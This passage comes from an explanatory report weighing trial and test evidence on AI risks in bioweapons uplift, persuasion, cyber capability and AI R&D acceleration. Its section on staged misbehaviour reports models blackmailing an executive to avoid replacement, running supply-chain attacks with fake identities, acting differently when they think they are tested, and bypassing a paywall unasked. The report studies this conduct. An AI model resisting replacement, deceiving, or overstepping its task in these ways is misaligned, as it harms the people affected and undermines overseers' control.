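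### What the null result rules out

With only nine successes among 153 people, the main result is compatible with a wide range of effects.

| Possible true effect of AI on completing the core tasks | Does the trial rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Half as many people succeed | No |
| No effect | No |
| Twice as many succeed | No |
| Three times as many succeed | Yes, narrowly |
| 10 more people in every 100 succeed | Borderline |
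| 15 more people in every 100 succeed | Yes |

The last two rows show differences instead of ratios. A 95% interval calculated from the same counts runs from about 10 percentage points fewer successes with AI to about 7 points more. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by the highest compatible ratio, 2.62, gives 17%, a gain of nearly 11 points. The two upper limits differ because the second calculation treats the 6.6% as exact, although it is based on only five successes.

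Righetti's higher estimate of deaths from bioterrorism assumes an increase of 10 percentage points. The trial therefore provides some evidence, though not strong, that AI models available in mid-2025 did not have that effect. Most participants were also still undergraduates, while Righetti's model concerns graduates in science and engineering.

The trial had too few participants to measure AI's effect reliably, because the tasks proved harder than expected. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion survey, experts and superforecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of rates were far too high, but both imply that AI roughly doubles the success rate, and the trial's results don't rule that out. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected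 the effect only about 36% of the time. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

Even a much larger trial would have measured only an average, which is the right measure of whether chatbots turn ordinary people into virologists. For an attack that needs only one capable person, the few who succeed matter more, and we can learn very little about them from four successes in one group and five in the other. The nine successes show that a small share of novices can complete these tasks within two months, with or without AI. But the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial also didn't test whether anyone could obtain the materials or avoid the police.

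Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. People may become better at using AI, and the models have improved. In the trial, the models' wrong answers especially hindered participants who were assembling DNA, and newer systems built for biology make fewer such errors. The trial is good evidence against the claim that the chatbots of summer 2025 gave beginners a huge advantage in laboratory work, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

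### Large gains on a computer

A trial in which people only answered questions and solved problems on a computer found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biological weapons, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts without AI, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them, although the experts had no more than 30 minutes per question.

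The two trials disagree mainly because their participants had different tasks. Stronger models cannot explain the disagreement, since both trials used models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When a model answers a written question, the participant only has to recognise the right answer and pass it on, but participants have to produce a healthy cell culture themselves. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do the work teaches things that text cannot.

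The methods differ too. The computer-based study had only 57 participants. Ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it in a fixed order, so the tasks they did with AI were not chosen at random. Some participants already had experience testing language models, which probably made them better at getting useful answers than people with four hours of training. A few found the full text of some questions online. These weaknesses make the exact figure of 4.16 doubtful, but they are unlikely to account for the whole effect.

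In both trials, people didn't use AI as effectively as they could have. On the computer tasks, the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. That comparison doesn't rule out a large benefit from AI, because participants chose how much to use it, and those who were struggling may have used it most.

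Together, the two trials suggest that AI had removed much of the knowledge barrier by mid-2025, while the practical barrier remained. A risk model that uses only the computer-based result could therefore be misleading. Treating the factor of 4.16 as the increase in the number of people able to make a virus assumes that practical work adds no further obstacle, and the laboratory trial calls that assumption into question.

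In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to weapons from the models, despite the models' safeguards.

### How Anthropic judged its own models

AI companies have to judge the danger before or soon after releasing a model, which leaves little time for an eight-week trial. Anthropic ran a planning exercise as an early substitute in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

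Zhang and colleagues report that people with Claude did notably better and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. Groups of that size can reveal only very large effects. If a trial simply counted successes and 2 of 10 people succeeded without AI, at least 8 of 10 would have to succeed with it for the difference to be significant on the usual two-sided test. Writing a plan is also closer to the computer-based tasks than to laboratory work, so the other trials would lead one to expect a large effect.

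Anthropic now uses two thresholds for AI help with chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for making known weapons and CB-2 for making new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered enough to keep a model below CB-2. Anthropic judges that these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts.

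A company that treats a model as having reached CB-1 is deciding to apply safeguards. It can do this without proof that the model would help a beginner succeed in a laboratory, so the decision is compatible with the null result from 2025. When the possible harm is an epidemic, a company can reasonably protect against an uncertain effect that no trial has demonstrated.

Anthropic also decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. It released the model in two versions on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply to use Mythos.

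Some of the evidence about Mythos 5.2 came from exercises in which people used the model to work on difficult scientific problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's main findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

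Those estimates of what would have happened without AI are opinions, and the laboratory trial gives a reason to distrust such opinions. Over the eight weeks, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the group that had AI became less convinced that it was helping. Participants who say a task would have been impossible without Mythos 5.2 may be right, but there was no comparison group to test this.

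Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety reports, agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2. But he doubts the method, because the scores rise a little with each model and Anthropic decides whether they are high enough without making clear what score would have crossed the threshold. He expects that a model will eventually make a sudden leap, or that someone will find a way around the models' weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

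His complaint about the missing number seems especially strong. Hong and colleagues named the outcome that would count before they saw the results. If Anthropic did the same, outsiders could tell whether a model had passed the test or the company had changed its threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does list an updated threshold for new weapons among recent changes to the company's policy. The update may well have been an improvement, since a threshold written for earlier models can measure the wrong thing.

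### Persuading people in a single conversation

Persuasion is easier to study than biological weapons, because researchers can safely let an AI system try to change people's minds about ordinary political questions. The trials can also be much larger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

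In the first three experiments, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a written conversation and rated the policy again. They were randomly assigned to talk to an AI system that tried to persuade them, a person who tried to persuade them, or an AI system that chatted neutrally about something else. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and the best could win £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the neutral chat, and how much further AI moved it.

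| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

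AI's advantage apparently came from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. Conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

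The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence, even though their company had collected money for the same charity for seven years.

These effects are large and well measured, but they were found in people who had agreed to take part in a study and gave their attention to a stranger or a machine, typically for 10 to 14 minutes.

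### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once, but a company could instruct its chatbot to be more subtle. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well that would work. They built a chatbot and had registered voters in three American states use it for four weeks so that they would get to know and trust it. Then they randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups.

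For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that was secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without those instructions, and at the end, one of these groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

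The researchers translated the results into votes on a proposal to pay everyone US$1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

That second result closely matches Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, though it looks much larger. On a more detailed measure, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. The scale spans four points from end to end, so this is about 12% of its length. The AI systems in the British experiments similarly moved people by about 13 points out of 100. A modest shift in average agreement can push many people from "neutral" to "support".

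The 1-point result needs the same care as the null result in biology, because its interval extends to 3.7 points, more than enough to decide many elections. The more detailed measure is more precise and suggests a real but small effect, about a tenth of that of the open conversation. It would therefore be wrong to describe the overall result as "no effect" rather than "little effect".

Covert persuasion worked so poorly partly because it rarely happened. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the trial. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. The researchers had chosen a policy connected to jobs and money because people often discuss those topics. On their platform,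 questions about immigration made up 0.3% of conversations, and those about abortion made up 0.04%.

The rarity of the arguments was only part of the explanation. Even among people who received them, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. A typical covert message devoted 54 words to basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to make the arguments saw more of them but did not change their minds more.

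The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would risk losing customers. It would also risk being caught, because outsiders can send a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and see whether its answers change.

Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their design could exaggerate or understate the danger. Few Americans have firm opinions about basic income, and the study paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so covert persuasion about a presidential candidate would probably achieve less. But the researchers only changed the chatbot's instructions, while a determined company could train the model to persuade and have it rely on slanted sources. People who use AI in more parts of their lives would also give it more opportunities to persuade them.

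### From one conversation to an electorate

A conversation that changes one person's mind is at least four steps away from changing an election result. People must be exposed to the persuasion, its effect must last, opponents must fail to cancel it out, and opinions must turn into votes. The calculation below starts from the 21-point effect of an open conversation. The figures in the other rows are assumptions, apart from the 15%, which is based on a measurement.

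| Step | First case | Extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who have the conversation | 10% | 100% |
| Immediate change in support among them | 21 points | 21 points |
| Share of the change that lasts until the election | 15% | 100% |
| Share left after the other side's messages | 50% | 100% |
| Share that turns into votes | 50% | 50% |
| Effect on the result | About 0.08 points | 10.5 points |

The same experimental result is compatible with an effect too small to notice in most elections and with a landslide. A landslide is unrealistic, since no campaign could have a long conversation with every voter just before an election while its opponents did nothing. But we cannot tell from the trials where the real effect would fall between these extremes.

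Exposure is probably the most important step. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. People who do raise politics are likely to be interested in it already and therefore harder to persuade. But campaigns can also contact people first. American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some reportedly use AI to talk with voters.

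Persistence is the step with the best data. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. It is impressive that a conversation of a few minutes had any effect after so long. Still, a campaign would have to talk to people shortly before they vote, or repeatedly, and these trials did not test a series of open conversations about the same policy over several months.

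In the experiments, each persuader argued without an opponent. In a real campaign both sides could use AI, and much of the effect might cancel out. Even then, Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the companies supplying both sides could still favor one of them by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If only one side could afford the best model, the other might not be able to overcome that advantage with better arguments or more talented volunteers.

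People do not always act on the views they report in surveys, so the effect of AI persuasion on behaviour is uncertain. The donation experiment shows that AI can influence actions, but giving away part of an unexpected £1 requires less commitment than voting against one's party. When participants could donate again about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the fundraisers still had a detectable effect.

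Fraud needs fewer of these steps. A criminal succeeds once the victim transfers the money, even if the victim regrets it the next morning. Usually nobody is arguing the other side, and the criminal can approach millions of people and profit from a few. People presumably guard their savings more carefully than a £1 bonus, but the persuasion trials still give more reason to worry about scams than about elections.

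## Tests of AI systems: what they can do and how fast that changes

The laboratory trial of AI help with biology lasted eight weeks, and by the time its results came out, newer models had replaced the ones its volunteers used. Testing a model without volunteers takes hours or days. The tester sets tasks whose results are easy to check, such as breaking into a practice computer, and counts how many the model completes. Developers and governments rely heavily on these capability tests to judge new models.

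Success in a test is more informative than failure. A model that completes a task can do it under the test's conditions, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions.

Even a clear success establishes only capability, the first of the six links between an AI system and society-wide harm. In a typical hacking test, the tester orders the attack, so the result is not evidence about motive. Testers often switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse, so the result is not evidence about access either. Practice networks usually have no security staff to notice an intruder and lock them out, and no hospital depends on them, so nobody suffers when they fail. Testers have good reason to switch safeguards off, because a low score with safeguards on could mean that the model was incapable or only that it refused,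 and safeguards can fail later.

### Two practice networks

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company's network. The simulation has 32 steps and takes human professionals about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. A later version of Mythos finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, though with so few attempts the improvement could easily be chance.

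AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI expected it to stay difficult for a long time, but two OpenAI models solved it the first time it was used (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| First results published | April 2026 | December 2026 |
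| Defences | Weak | Many standard protections |
| Did testers plant a way in? | Yes | No |
| Most successful model in those results | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Complete successes | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. The models were told only to gain administrator-level control of the research part of the network, and they had no help. They ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

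GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost US$168, compared with 42.6 hours and US$429 for GPT-6 Astra. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Some reports contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it.

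Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of a high success rate, but not of a perfect one. A model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve runs (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

### What the models did not have to overcome

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists many limits that AISI acknowledged. The most important is that Zero Energy had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to an attack. A real security team would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra. Because nobody was watching for attacks, the test cannot show whether the model would have gone undetected, kept its access or done lasting damage.

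A mistake in the setup also gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started as intruders who were already inside the network. The test is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one. A real attacker can sometimes get inside in other ways, such as by tricking an employee.

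AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud services or real users. These differences could make an attack easier, because there is less to search, or harder, because there are fewer mistakes to exploit.

The lack of internet access and a human partner also held the models back, and a larger budget might have helped them. AISI therefore treats the result as a lower bound on what they can do.

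The low cost matters even if defenders stop most attacks. If a security team stopped 99 out of 100 attempts, then at US$168 per attempt, each success would cost a criminal gang an average of US$16,800, which it could recover from a single ransom. This assumes that the team learns nothing from the failed attempts and that the gang can use the model without its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives some evidence about that second assumption. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten such requests and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 59% (1 − 0.915^10). But OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers high-risk, so a real attacker might not get ten tries. One forbidden answer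 is also much less useful than 15 hours of unrestricted work.

### Why scores can jump

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Part of the change from no successes to only successes within months may come from the scoring, which counts only complete attacks, rather than from a leap in ability. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and one failure ends it. A model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes about 3% of its attacks (0.9^32). At 99% per step it finishes 72%, and at 99.8% it finishes 94%. Models can often retry a failed step, which weakens the effect, but a steady improvement in reliability can still look sudden under this scoring.

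A test with many separate tasks shows more gradual progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, two and a half times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol's 34, but left 140 unsolved.

Even if the scoring exaggerates how suddenly the models improved, the danger can still rise suddenly, because an attacker needs to complete the whole attack. A model that reliably completes 31 of 32 steps may be of little use to a criminal who lacks the skill to do the last one.

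AISI believes its result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Both criteria describe what a model can do, so "Critical" does not mean that a disaster is likely.

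### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, claiming a leap in both finding software flaws and exploiting them. Sceptics called this marketing, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the public evidence supported Anthropic's claim much better for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

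Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. In April, Mythos Preview reached a level that the trend would have reached around November, a lead of about seven months (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend. The two models had seemed equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older benchmarks.

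No comparable benchmark existed for finding flaws, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations had disclosed. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The increase seems to be an effect of Mythos, but some of it may have come from more searching rather than a better model, because Anthropic had also offered up to US$100 million in free use of its models to organisations that would search their software.

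A fair comparison would therefore give Mythos and an older model the same budget and the same code, which no AI tool had already searched. Epoch AI had only indirect evidence of how the two would compare. One company reported that small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos also searched curl, a widely used and heavily checked program that other AI tools had already scanned. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools, but curl may have had few flaws left to find.

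Mythos seemed to raise fewer false alarms than earlier models and to judge better which flaws were serious. This saves defenders time, because someone has to check every alarm. Epoch AI concluded that the danger was not just hype and that, if such models became widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

### Twice as fast

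If a model is seven months ahead of the trend, anyone who planned by the trend has seven months less to prepare. If the trend itself becomes steeper, they lose more time with every new model. The best evidence on whether the trend is getting steeper is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

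METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR estimates the overall speedup at "around twice" but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

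When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models might have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic's models might be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guesses that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but it had no decisive evidence that AI was. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has sped up since 2023 on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Their scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR's comparison period began before developers released reasoning models, so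 some of the doubling could come from the switch to them rather than from AI's help with research.

Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment and openly described what it could not publish, which is a reason to trust it, but the public cannot check much of its conclusion.

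The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues consider such tasks weak evidence about self-improvement. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* similarly criticizes METR's best-known measure, the length of task that AI can complete. Of the 170 tasks behind that measure, 66 took people 30 seconds or less, and only seven were complex AI research tasks that took them at least eight hours.

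The problem gets worse as models improve, because a test that every model passes cannot show which is best. In another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters a great deal for anyone preparing. Progress that used to take two years takes about 18 months at 1.3 times the old speed, 12 months at double the speed, and 8 months at triple the speed. A government that needs two years to pass a law would be late in all three cases. A company that needs a year to replace its old computers would be in time in the slowest case, just barely in time in the middle one, and late in the fastest.

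Warnings can also arrive late. Anthropic's August risk report covered the danger that AI research would become automated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The delay did no apparent harm, but if AI progress doubled in speed, more than seven months' worth of progress at the earlier pace would happen in less than four months.

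### How long until anyone can download it

Developers can restrict who uses their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI does with the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra. These restrictions delay wider access to such capabilities until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts this delay at six to seven months, as of October 2026.

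In July, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models that performed similarly. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, since the two groups used different methods and their ranges overlap.

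If the delay stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, would appear in May or June 2027. This date is rough because the delay is a typical figure, and a model far ahead of the trend could take longer to match. Chinese developers could also stop releasing their best models, or someone could steal and publish a closed model's parameters much sooner.

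Once people can download a model, nobody can monitor its users or withdraw it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, one such model, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by SaferAI. Even if it had refused, a skilled user could retrain it to comply.

If open-weight models stay a fixed time behind frontier models, faster progress means defenders must prepare for more change in the same period. For example, if the lag is six months and frontier models start improving twice as fast, defenders have six months to prepare for as much improvement as used to take a year.

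Six months is long enough to find and fix many flaws, and software makers issued fixes at record rates in the summer of 2026. But a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which helps them attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly US$1,000 each. Hospitals and water companies often use equipment that takes years to replace, so a warning of six or seven months is far too short for them.

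The delay also helps explain why an alarming test result may not immediately lead to a wave of attacks. Even so, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, although attackers used only familiar weaknesses.

### Misbehaviour in staged settings

The tests described so far measure what a model can do when someone asks. Researchers study what a model might do without being asked by building artificial situations in which breaking the rules would help it reach a goal. These experiments help test the claim that an AI system might act against people's wishes, which theory alone supports only weakly.

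The best-known example is an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025. Each model, acting as an email assistant at a fictional company, learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and it knew of no such case in real use.

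More recently, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. In 29.2% of simulations, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, meaning it tampered with software that other software depends on. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model invented identities and submitted malicious code, but touched no real systems.

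OpenAI's own results seem to contradict this. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the limits of its task. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 simulated tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's rate is about one flag in 1,600 tasks, while AISI's figure is almost one in three.

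Both results can be right, because how often a model misbehaves depends on the situation. AISI's simulations evidently offered far more opportunity or incentive to misbehave than OpenAI's. We can't apply either rate to everyday use without knowing how often similar situations arise there. Even the lower rate would produce about 630 serious flags per million tasks, although a flag doesn't necessarily mean harm occurred. A model can also be safer than its predecessor and still behave badly in some settings.

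Critics object that such settings are contrived. Researchers may try many scenarios until one produces a striking result, and a model trained on many stories about rogue AI may simply continue the story. These are strong reasons not to treat 96% or 29.2% as a forecast. They are weaker reasons to doubt that the tendency exists, because people also plant stories and false information in the systems that real AI agents use, and an agent can do real harm by following a plot.

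The artificial setting can also make a model look safer than it is. In one version of the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. The runs were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the model's belief may not have caused the difference. But the result does not support the idea that models misbehave only because they recognise a test.

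Researchers can answer the objection better by changing one feature of a scenario at a time, such as the threat of replacement, and by checking whether similar behaviour occurs where nobody staged it. There are a few such cases. Anthropic says that during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, though AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic also says that Claude bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts for an internal statistics project, without anyone asking it to. The paywall case is better evidence that models overstep their instructions in practice, because it arose in ordinary work. But it involved publicly relevant totals and no voter records, and it is much less serious than an AI system trying to take control.

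## Statistics on cyberattacks and losses

In tests, frontier models can now take over a well-protected practice network for a few hundred dollars. If such abilities were already causing extra damage in the real world, recorded attacks and losses should be rising faster than before. Recorded attacks jumped in the autumn of 2026, but the FBI's figures on losses end in 2025, before that jump. Those figures show that losses grew more slowly after 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, than in the three years before.

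### The autumn rise

Three officials of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in a blog post published on 24 November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that victims suffered effects ranging from outages to compromised systems. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model carry out the steps of an attack by itself. Security testers originally built such software to find weaknesses in their clients' defences. According to Martin, one framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October.

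The NCSC gave no count, so outsiders cannot tell whether "marked" means 20% or 500%. Its dating of the rise to September is also puzzling. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. On 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC gave the September date, experts still saw no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*.

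These statements may all have been accurate at the time, because victims often discover an intrusion weeks after it happens. Criminals may also have switched to AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. If there are 1,000 attacks every month and the share that uses AI goes from 5% to 40%, AI-assisted attacks rise eightfold with no additional victims.

The FBI's warning of 5 December has no numbers either. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the campaigns began by October and targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The FBI named no victims and announced no arrests. It called the campaigns "SI-enabled" because a presidential order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". People still choose the targets and supervise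 the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026).

ThreatRoundup also gives a rough idea of how far Artex has spread. The tool came out in July and disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but people kept using it. Internet scans up to late November found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed online, 7,596 of which first appeared after 8 October. Some of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers, so the total is not a count of attackers.

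People can also mistake ordinary failures for attacks. In the weeks before the FBI's warning, outages hit Microsoft platforms, the US Department of Agriculture and the National Security Agency. Skinner notes that officials blamed technical faults for most of the disruption, although the Department of Agriculture did report a security incident. According to Johnson, some of the outages seem to have come from the rush to install fixes for flaws that AI had found. If so, AI contributed to disruption that counts of attacks would leave out, because there was no attacker.

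### Japan's 830 reports

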